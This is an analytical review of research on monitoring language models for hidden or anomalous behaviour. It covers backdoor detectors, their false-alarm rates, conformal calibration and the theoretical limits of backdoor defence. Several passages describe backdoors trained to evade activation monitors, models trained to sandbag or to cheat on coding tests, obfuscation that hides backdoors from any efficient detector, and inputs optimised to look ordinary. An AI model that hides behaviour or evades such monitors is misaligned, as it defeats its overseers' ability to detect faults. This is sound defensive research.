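With the extra names, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The table breaks down the Llama average by task, with the scores from all layers combined.

| Task | AUROC | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
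|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring | 1.000 each | Yes |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.541 | Yes |
| Population of cities | 0.491 | Yes |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.532 | No |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.517 | No |
| Science questions | 0.365 | No |

On the last three tasks, Llama didn't learn to answer differently for Bob, so there was no faulty process to detect. The paper includes the sentence task in one list of these failures but omits it from another. The average of 0.741 covers all ten tasks, including these three. The average over the other seven is 0.857, though two of those scores are still close to chance.

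An accidental imbalance in the answers also complicates the population results. All of Alice's easy questions had the answer "true" and none of her hard ones did, so the test questions differed from the reference set for reasons unrelated to Bob. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of detector averaged 0.867 across Mistral's layers on the population questions. Detection failed on the sentiment task even though that task had no such extreme imbalance and Llama clearly learned Bob's rule for it.

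### Did the detectors find the rule or the character?

Even with 32 names, a detector could succeed without responding to the faulty rule. During fine-tuning, the model has to learn which characters are like Bob, so its activations may represent "this is a Bob-like character" before it answers. A distance score could detect that representation.

The best evidence that a novelty score can be high when a model isn't working differently inside comes from modular addition on Mistral. The model failed to learn Bob's rule for this task, so it probably processed his questions much as it processed Alice's. Mahalanobis distance still separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.875 across layers. The score succeeded in detecting Bob, but it looks like a false alarm if the goal is to detect a faulty process.

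Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 where they agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, and the difference on Llama was similarly small. So the detectors weren't simply recognising wrong answers, but we would expect the same result from a detector that recognises the character.

A method closer to Christiano's idea would measure which activations affected the answer. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the difference between "Yes" and "No" would change if they replaced the output of each attention head with its average. They applied the local outlier factor, the density-based score, to these estimated effects instead of to the activations. The average AUROC hardly changed on Mistral (from 0.846 to 0.850) and fell on Llama (from 0.762 to 0.730). The one striking exception was the sentence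 task on Mistral, where it rose from 0.513 to 0.957, so information about causes can sometimes reveal a difference that distance does not. In EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, mechanistic methods also didn't consistently beat methods that use only activations.

Scoring a whole batch of test questions together worked better. One such method finds directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted examples do, and uses them to score each question. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The batch must already contain many of Bob's questions, so the method is better suited to auditing past traffic than to stopping the first bad answer.

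These results are AUROCs, which are not measured at a fixed false-positive rate. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but warn that performance on realistic tasks could fall to chance.

### Nudging the weights

Most other tests use backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers therefore know exactly which inputs should be flagged. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test for backdoors without looking at activations. They change the model's weights slightly and observe which outputs are affected together.

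The measurement uses the loss, a number that is high when the model assigns a low probability to an output. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's own output on each trusted input and on the new input.
2. Change the weights slightly, about 1,000 times for a language model. Each step adds random noise, follows the loss downhill on some clean examples, and pulls the weights back towards their original values.
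3. After each change, compute the loss on every recorded output.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations.

A low average correlation means that the trusted inputs don't account for the new output. Suppose the losses on a trusted input after four changes are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new input with losses of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, although its losses vary much less. A new input with losses of 3, 1, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0.

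Keenan and colleagues offer a reason why this should work. A planted behaviour that damaged ordinary performance would be easy to notice, so one that stays hidden has to depend on combinations of weights that barely affect ordinary outputs. They checked this on a tiny image classifier with about 12,500 weights, ranking directions in weight space by how much they mattered to the trusted images. The first 208 directions contained 90% of the loss gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 to contain as much for backdoored images. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was 1.15. This supports the theory, but only by a small margin, and large models may be different.

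On language models, the method separated triggered prompts from clean ones almost perfectly:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method tested | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
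| A tag, with training to hide from activation detectors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third row is the most informative about activation scores. Its trigger is a meaning that can be worded in many ways, and Mahalanobis distance misses it almost completely. Mahalanobis distance is good at detecting an odd tag, but an odd tag is also an odd input.

The last column is harder to interpret. In all four tests, the trigger makes the model print the same hostile sentence, while clean prompts get normal chat answers. Keenan and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that produced the sentence and the clean prompts that didn't, so searching the outputs for that sentence would also score 1.000. Christiano's problem requires a model to give the same output for two different reasons. The image tests come closer to this, because in one backdoored classifier, images that truly belonged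 to the backdoor's target class separated clearly from triggered images that received the same label.

We don't know the false-positive rate for language models, since the paper doesn't fix a threshold for them. For images, it uses a rating that combines blocked attacks with lost accuracy:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

The rating is 0.5 for no defence and about 1 for a perfect one. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. But a detector can rate well despite many false alarms. One that lowers attack success by 96 points also gets 0.93 if it lowers accuracy on clean images by 10 points by blocking correctly classified ones. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger.

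Functional attribution is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B with a high-end graphics processor. On the smaller Gemma model it takes 12 seconds, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor on every input and using functional attribution to check the ones it flags. This would reduce false alarms, but it couldn't catch a backdoor that the first monitor missed, such as one trained to evade it.

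### Copying the model's ordinary behaviour

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address a harder problem, in which an auditor receives a finished model and doesn't have an example of the trigger. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles those prompts. It never sees the trigger, so it has no reason to learn the hidden behaviour. The score of a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models:

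score(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is the activation at the prompt's last token and the sum runs over layers. A second version uses the angle between the activations instead of the distance. Training the copy also puts the two models in similar coordinates, which a comparison between models needs.

Haselhorst and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger had angle scores 204 standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts. Prompts that only came close to the trigger also scored high. Questions about Harry Potter were 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise were 2.7 above. An auditor could therefore find roughly what a trigger is about without guessing it exactly. This is unlikely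 to work when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

To test this more widely, they ranked 518 groups of prompts for each of twelve suspect models and measured how close to the top the relevant groups came. On this measure, 1 is a perfect ranking. These are the results for the angle score:

| Suspect | Ranking quality | Random ranking |
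|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| A model trained to underperform on tests without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| A model trained to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect result depends on a single relevant group, about grading criteria. The model's training had focused on that area, so Haselhorst and colleagues can't separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the ordinary effects of that training. They also wrote a few groups to be near the triggers. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and another judge might have ranked the borderline cases differently.

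The output is a ranking, so there is no false-positive rate, but we can estimate how much irrelevant material an auditor would have to read. The top 5% of 518 groups is about 26, and no suspect had more than 12 relevant groups, so more than half of that list would be irrelevant even if the ranking were perfect.

A large difference also doesn't have to come from a hidden behaviour. Two models trained separately to refuse harmful requests may process those requests differently for harmless reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish such differences from tampering.

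Training the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean model more closely made the backdoor harder to find but also less reliable. In one version, the topic fell from 1st to 31st in the ranking while the backdoor responded to 48% of its triggers, which could still be enough to do harm.

### A fixed threshold on backdoored models

Of the three methods from 2026, only Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints, which scores changes between layers, has a measured false-positive rate on language models. Min and colleagues tested it on 56 combinations of four models, two planted behaviours (negative answers and refusals of ordinary requests) and seven kinds of trigger.

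| Model | Triggered inputs missed | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The figures for missed inputs exclude one backdoored model each for Llama and the larger Qwen. Including them raises the averages to 9.4% and 6.8%. In both excluded models, the planted behaviour also appeared on clean inputs, and the detector missed about 77% of triggered inputs. Min and colleagues exclude them because the method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs. That assumption is fair for a test of backdoor detection, but the failure matters for other uses, because the detector learns to treat an unwanted process as normal if it is already active on the reference inputs.

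The method also flagged many prompts in models with no backdoor, including 92 to 100% of one family of role-play jailbreaks. It flagged harmful requests with no jailbreak attached as well, from 27% on Llama to 92% on the larger Qwen. A model that refuses such a request is probably working as its developer intended, so these flags don't indicate a faulty process. A generic calibration set also failed to transfer to emails and code, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the kind of text.

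To test whether the trigger's wording or the backdoor causes the high scores, we could run the same triggered prompts through the model as it was before anyone added the backdoor. If the scores were equally high, the detector would be responding to the wording. If they rose only in the backdoored model, this would be much better evidence of a new internal process.

### What no detector can guarantee

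How well could any detector do against an attacker who knows how it works? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which gives each input the label 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the trigger a different label from f, but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
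4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If attackers knew it before choosing f, they could choose a function that already has an odd exception at the trigger and "insert the backdoor" by removing that exception. The defender might then see the same kind of function and input whether or not there is a backdoor, and could only guess.

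With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. Such a rule can give a single point either label, but no such rule gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed chance of winning is

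max(1/2, 1 − c × VC × ε)

where c stands for a factor that stays between fixed limits. The defender can therefore approach certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

In the proof, the defender looks at the function's labels on m random inputs, uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual label. The probability that the prediction is wrong is at most about VC/m. The probability that the sample includes an input whose label the backdoor changed is at most about mε. If VC is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, then m = 30,000 keeps both probabilities at about 3%, and repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote reduces the error further. If ε is instead one in a thousand, no value of m keeps both small.

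A large neural network can represent a huge variety of functions, so its VC dimension is very high and the guarantee covers only extremely rare changes. Computing time also limits detection. Christiano and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector works for all circuits of reasonable size, a class that includes practically any computation we could run. The attacker can scramble the function so that a defender can read every part of it and still not find the backdoor in a practical amount of time. This limit also applies to functional attribution.

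These are worst-case results. They rule out a universal guarantee, but ordinary training may never produce such a well-hidden backdoor. Detection is easy for some simpler functions. If the function is a small decision tree and its inputs are uniformly distributed, there is a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once.

Detection is even harder without the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues cite earlier work that constructs backdoors that no efficient test can find from the model alone. An auditor in Haselhorst and colleagues' position therefore can't treat a clean result as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour. Keenan and colleagues note that attackers can optimise inputs to produce ordinary-looking activations, which is a more immediate problem for activation monitors.

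### From planted behaviours to ones nobody planted

Researchers use planted behaviours because they can't compute an AUROC without knowing which inputs make the model work differently. But planting makes the problem artificial. Many triggers are odd pieces of text, so a detector can succeed by recognising the text, and the planted response is often one fixed phrase. The researcher also knows what to leave out of the reference set, whereas a developer could easily include examples of a bad behaviour that nobody has noticed.

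Training a narrow behaviour into a finished model may also give the behaviour a more separate mechanism than it would otherwise have. A habit that develops throughout training, such as agreeing too readily with users, might share most of its mechanism with ordinary helpfulness. The habit may then be a familiar process that is active slightly too often, with no distinct process to detect.

The censorship results are the closest we have to an unplanted case, since the researchers didn't install the behaviour. With the angle score, politically sensitive prompts were 5.0 standard deviations out on Qwen and 0.9 on DeepSeek, compared with 7 to 205 for the triggers of the eight backdoored models. We would expect this if planted behaviours are easier to find. But these are only two models, and we don't know whether their developers deliberately trained them to censor.

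A detector's failure to find planted behaviour is therefore usually more informative than a success. If Mahalanobis distance can't detect Bob's sentiment rule, which Llama clearly learned, we shouldn't rely on it to find a subtler process that nobody has described. Backdoors trained to evade detectors are an exception, because a detector that misses them could still find accidental faults, which no attacker has hidden.

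Better tests would use behaviour that a model already has. The Alignment Research Center suggests asking a model whether at least one of two statements is true. The model can answer "yes" because of either statement. Researchers could fit a detector on questions where only the first statement is true and test it on questions where only the second is, with the same topics and format in both sets. The answer would be "yes" in both sets and the wording equally familiar, so a higher score would be much better evidence that the model had computed its answer differently.

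## How often do novelty detectors raise false alarms?

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) means little without the share of unsafe or unusual inputs it catches at the same threshold. Chen and colleagues measured both on six language models.

For each model, they fitted the detectors on 80% of their roughly 206,000 safe examples and kept the rest as ordinary test inputs. They added about 314,000 unsafe examples in three categories: requests for harmful content, toxic or hateful language, and adversarial prompts from eight attack methods. The table shows the share of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false positive rate, averaged over the three categories. FREQMASK-KM compares an input's SAE feature strengths with those of the nearest cluster of safe examples.

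| Model | AUROC of FREQMASK-KM | Caught by FREQMASK-KM | Caught by the best unsupervised detector | Caught by a supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 28.7% | 35.9% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 67.5% | 69.4% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 42.9% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 53.5% | 72.5% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26.4% | 64.2% | 94.2% |

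On Llama 3 8B, the best unsupervised detector, FREQMASK-KM, missed more than half of the unsafe examples, while the probe missed fewer than one in ten. The best unsupervised detector was a Gaussian mixture on Qwen3 and GPT-oss, and a one-class SVM on Ministral. Finding the best one for a new model requires unsafe examples.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled unsafe examples, presumably of the same three kinds. A new type of attack would probably narrow the gap, but the test doesn't show by how much.

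The 45.7% may also be too favourable. In a later test, Chen and colleagues pooled all the unsafe examples instead of averaging over categories. At the same 5% FPR on familiar safe inputs, FREQMASK-KM caught only 13.7% of them on Llama 3, and its detection rate on Qwen3 fell from 42.9% to 0.0%. Pooling gives the largest category more weight, which could explain some of the drop. But pooling can hardly explain the whole drop on Qwen3, since two of the three categories would have to make up less than 0.2% of the unsafe examples.

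### Why the AUROC looks better

On Llama 3, the probe catches about twice as many unsafe examples as FREQMASK-KM at a 5% FPR, but its AUROC of 0.972 is only 0.035 higher. AUROC understates the difference because it averages the true-positive rate (TPR) over every FPR from 0 to 100%, and most of that range is useless in practice.

At FPRs up to 5%, FREQMASK-KM's TPR is at most 0.457, so this part of the curve contributes at most 0.05 × 0.457 = 0.023 to the total area of 0.937. The rest contributes at least 0.914, so the average TPR over FPRs from 5% to 100% is at least 0.914/0.95, or 96%. FREQMASK-KM does very well at thresholds that flag half of all ordinary inputs, but nobody would use such thresholds.

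If safe and unsafe scores both followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.937 would catch about 70% of unsafe inputs at a 5% FPR. FREQMASK-KM catches far fewer, probably because a minority of safe inputs get very high scores and raise the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested the threshold with an overall FPR of 5% on each of the 98 Llama 3 clusters with at least ten safe examples. It flagged none of the safe examples in 71 clusters and more than half of them in 7. An overall FPR of 5% can therefore mean that most users never see a false alarm, while people who regularly send one particular kind of harmless request get flagged most of the time.

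Ranking detectors by AUROC can even put them in the wrong order. On Ministral, the one-class SVM had a lower AUROC than FREQMASK-KM (0.829 against 0.914) but caught slightly more unsafe examples at a 5% FPR. On Llama 3, a one-class SVM with a similar AUROC (0.841) caught only 18.5% of the unsafe examples at the same FPR.

### When almost every input is safe

Chen and colleagues' test set contained far more unsafe examples than safe ones, whereas in ordinary use almost everything is safe. This difference doesn't change the true positive rate or the false positive rate, but it means that a much smaller share of flags would be correct in ordinary use than in the test.

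Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is unsafe. With a TPR of 45.7% and an FPR of 5%, the detector gives

1,000 × 0.457 = 457 correct flags

999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 false alarms

Only 457 of the 50,407 flags (0.9%) are correct. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would work for 840 hours and find an unsafe input about once every two hours. At the pooled test's true positive rate of 13.7%, only 0.3% of flags would be correct.

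In general, if a share π of inputs is unsafe,

share of flags that are correct = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

When π is small, the FPR matters far more than the TPR. The supervised probe would catch 905 unsafe inputs instead of 457, but at the same FPR it would still raise 49,950 false alarms, so only 1.8% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at a TPR of 45.7%, the FPR would have to be about 0.046%, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the test. A stricter threshold would also lower the TPR, so the FPR would have to be even lower than that.

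Operators who get too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which Chen and colleagues warn would also let more unsafe inputs through. They say they don't recommend using unsupervised detectors alone in place of supervised ones.

### Thousands of tests on one text

The arithmetic above assumes one decision per input, but a detector that scores every token at each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers makes 32,000 decisions on a 1,000-token text. If each score has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its threshold on ordinary text, the expected number of false alarms is

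32 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 32 per text

This expected number is the same whether or not the scores are independent. If they were independent, practically every ordinary text would raise at least one alarm. But neighbouring layers have similar activations because they share a residual stream, so the alarms would cluster, and some texts might have hundreds while others have none.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a text below 5%, each test would need an FPR of 0.05/32,000, or one in 640,000. The correction works however the scores depend on each other, but it is stricter than necessary when many of them rise and fall together. It also requires a very large number of ordinary scores, because a few thousand are too few to estimate the rate of a one-in-640,000 event.

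Treating the whole search as a single test is usually better. We put the layers' scores on a common scale, record the highest of the 32,000 scores for each ordinary text, and choose the threshold that 5% of these maxima exceed. The FPR per text is then about 5%, whether or not the scores are independent. But the threshold only suits texts about as long as those used to set it. A text of 10,000 tokens gives 320,000 scores, so its maximum tends to be higher even if nothing in it is unusual.

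### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any novelty score into a statement about false alarms by ranking a new input among ordinary ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied how well this works for finding outliers. The method sets aside n ordinary calibration inputs that played no part in fitting the detector. For a score that is high on unusual inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

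p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

If 12 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x, then p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 gives an FPR of at most 5%, because for an ordinary input,

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. So it has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, regardless of the distribution's shape or the number of dimensions in the activations. A poor score will give small p-values to few of the unusual inputs, but it won't raise the FPR.

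The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. An unlucky set with too few high scores gives a threshold that is too low, and the detector then raises too many false alarms for as long as the developer uses that set. If scores have no ties, the actual FPR of a detector with target α follows a known distribution:

FPR ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is (n + 1)α rounded down

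With a target of 5%, the standard deviation of the actual FPR is about 2.1 percentage points for 100 calibration inputs and 0.7 for 1,000. Lower targets require more calibration data. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a detector with a target of 1% could quite possibly have an actual FPR above 1.5%. They also provide stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, their adjustment raises a p-value of about 0.025 to 0.038, which reduces sensitivity somewhat.

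The p-value also can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, no text can get a p-value below 0.001, however unusual it is. A detector with a threshold of one in 640,000, like the one for 32,000 separate tests, would need at least 639,999 calibration inputs to flag anything.

### Controlling the share of false flags

Reviewers usually care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the share of ordinary inputs that are flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false flags at or below a target α. Given m inputs, it sorts their p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r × α/m, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, even though sharing one calibration set makes them dependent.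 The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets.

Suppose we want at most 10% of the flags on the service's million inputs to be false on average. To flag 457 inputs, the procedure would need all their p-values to be at most 457 × 0.1/1,000,000, or about 0.000046. That would require at least about 22,000 calibration inputs and a threshold that fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary inputs exceed. FREQMASK-KM catches its 457 unsafe inputs with a threshold that 5% of ordinary inputs exceed, about a thousand times too many. The procedure would therefore flag far fewer inputs, or none.

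Bates and colleagues saw the same thing on real data with a variant of the procedure. They set a target of 20% false flags and used test sets in which 10% of the items were outliers. On credit card transactions, about 19% of the flags were false and the detector caught 68% of the frauds. On the ALOI dataset, the detector stayed within the target but caught almost none of the outliers. Controlling false flags can't make a weak score useful, but it does prevent 50,000 worthless flags.

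Combining p-values to judge a whole batch carries a higher risk of false alarms. Fisher's method, a standard choice, adds up −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too high. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values share a calibration set. An unlucky set makes all of them slightly too small, and these errors add up. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples with three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a target false alarm rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They give a correction, which anyone monitoring traffic in batches would need.

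### When ordinary inputs change

All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new ordinary inputs together would not change their joint distribution. This assumption fails if users start sending a new kind of harmless text. A new input is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the formula cannot correct for this.

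A small change in the scores can raise the FPR substantially. Suppose ordinary scores follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold gives an FPR of 5%. The FPR becomes 26% if the average ordinary score rises by one standard deviation, and 64% if it rises by two.

Chen and colleagues measured how high the false alarm rate can get on real text. They took about 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, and about 44,000 from a collection of ordinary requests to an AI assistant. Both datasets count as harmless, and neither was in the reference set. The researchers then applied the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs.

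| Model | New harmless inputs flagged | AUROC with new harmless inputs included |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.265 |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 0.522 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.386 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 0.750 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 0.454 |

These results are for FREQMASK-KM without any correction. The detector did worse than guessing on three of the six models. The AUROC depends on how many of the harmless test inputs are new, so it would fall less for a service whose traffic changes less. The flag rates don't depend on this mix, and they are high enough that even a modest change in traffic would matter. If a tenth of the ordinary inputs to our imaginary service came from domains like these, and the service ran Qwen3, false alarms would rise from about 50,000 to about 128,000.

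Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to covariate shift, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes. The usual approach gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new traffic. If legal questions go from 5% to 50% of the traffic, the legal questions in the calibration set get more weight. The approach requires a good estimate of how the traffic has changed, and it can't help with a domain that the calibration set doesn't contain.

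A simpler approach is to refresh the calibration set regularly with recent traffic. If only one input in a thousand is unsafe and the target FPR is 5%, a few unsafe inputs in the set will do little harm. But the detector will also adapt to any gradual change, including one that someone would want to know about.

### Calibrating with a few labels

Chen and colleagues' remedy uses a few labelled examples. They found that unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs gather in different clusters. In all six models, half of the unsafe examples fall in 2 to 9 of the model's 50 to 200 clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fall in 1 to 3 other clusters.

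They therefore replace the novelty score s with a corrected score that depends on the input's cluster c:

g = a(c) × s + b(c)

Suppose harmless stories fall in one cluster with scores around 20, and hateful responses fall in another with scores around 12. A single threshold of 15 flags the stories and misses the hateful responses. If the corrected score is a × score + b, with a = 1 in both clusters, b = −25 for the stories and b = −10 for the hateful responses, the corrected scores are about −5 and 2, and a threshold of 0 flags only the hateful responses. The values have to differ between clusters, because using the same positive a and the same b everywhere would leave the order of the scores unchanged.

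The calibration sample contains 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new harmless ones and half of the familiar safe ones. For a typical model, this includes about 3,100 unsafe and 540 new harmless examples. Chen and colleagues fit a logistic regression in each cluster, weighting the examples to correct for the unequal sampling. Many clusters have few or no labelled examples, so they add a penalty, with its strength chosen by cross-validation, that pulls each cluster's a and b towards the values that fit all the labelled examples together. A cluster's a can be negative, which helps where unsafe inputs lie closer to the centre than safe ones.

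The results on the remaining examples are very good:

| Model | New harmless inputs flagged after calibration | AUROC after calibration | Unsafe inputs caught after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.2% | 0.986 | 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 1.2% | 0.973 | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 0.978 | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.3% | 0.985 | 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 4.1% | 0.969 | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.6% | 0.962 | 68.1% |

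Far fewer labels also help. With roughly ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUROC was already between 0.730 and 0.892.

But this is no longer unsupervised novelty detection, because someone has to collect unsafe examples, notice that a new harmless domain has appeared and label some of it. The corrected detector is a classifier that uses the novelty score as one of its inputs, and possibly not the main one. A classifier that used only an input's cluster, and gave each cluster its more common label, would be right at least 72% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. We calculated this from the cluster shares that Chen and colleagues report for five models, assuming equal numbers of familiar safe and unsafe inputs.

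The test also used the same two harmless domains for calibration and evaluation, so it shows only that a few labels can correct false alarms on a domain the developer already knows about. A new domain could cause false alarms again, unless it falls in clusters that the calibration has already marked as harmless.

### What Google reports using

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of activation monitoring in a commercial product. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. These probes are supervised, trained on prompts labelled as attack or non-attack. The paper compares several kinds of probe with language models prompted to do the same classification, and doesn't report using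 an unsupervised novelty detector. It covers one company and one kind of misuse, so it isn't evidence of what other developers run.

Requests for help with a cyberattack look much like requests for help defending against one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. To limit false alarms, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted mix of errors, giving the most weight to false alarms on traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. They also measured false alarms separately on several kinds of harmless input, including long prompts, conversations with several turns and harmless prompts chosen to be hard to classify. Separate measurements are more informative than one overall false positive rate, which can be low even when the detector constantly flags one group of users.

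Even with labelled training data, the probes were vulnerable to distribution shift. Those trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones, and one existing design, which takes a weighted average over tokens, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines tokens, for example by using the highest-scoring token in place of the weighted average, but they conclude that performing well across different kinds of input requires both a better design and varied training data. Their methods also did little to stop attackers who adapted to the probe.

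Combining the probe with a language model may reduce errors further. The probe accepts inputs that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. The language model had to check only about 8% of inputs, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

A novelty detector could also serve as the first stage of such a system. In the example with a million inputs, a language model would check the 50,407 that FREQMASK-KM flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the ordinary ones. That would leave about 411 correct flags and 500 false alarms, so 45% of the final flags would be correct instead of 0.9%. The 1% may be optimistic, because the ordinary inputs that the detector flags may also be harder for the language model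 to classify. The system would still miss 589 of the 1,000 unsafe inputs, 543 of them because the novelty detector did not flag them.

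## Why are ordinary inputs flagged and unusual ones missed?

A novelty score measures how far an activation lies from the reference activations, but its users usually want to know whether the input comes from a different source than the reference set. Li and colleagues argue that these are different questions, so a detector can measure the distance perfectly and still be wrong about the source. Ordinary inputs can have distant activations for trivial reasons, and inputs from a new source can have activations close to the reference ones.

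### The wrong question

The simplest example in their paper is a small image classifier trained to tell apart aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it does with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had learned only the features it needed to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, presumably ones like fur and ears, which dogs also have. The dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with the cats', so a different distance measure would hardly have helped.

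Larger models have a milder version of this problem. The oracle described earlier couldn't cleanly separate the harder datasets. It used activations from four classifiers, two vision transformers and two ResNets (an older design), all trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Another source of error is that the useful information may lie in a few directions out of hundreds. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues found the principal components of the familiar and unfamiliar images together, kept the best-performing number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256), and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. This gave the average gain of more than 10 points mentioned earlier. Picking the best of four options on the test data inflates the result slightly, but surely not by 10 points. In the vision transformers, this step closed nearly the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance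 and the oracle, so the information was mostly present but obscured by irrelevant directions.

Developers can't copy this fix unless they have the unfamiliar images. Even then, it may not help with other kinds of unfamiliar image. In one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect new kinds of object made the detector worse at recognising textures and wildlife photographs.

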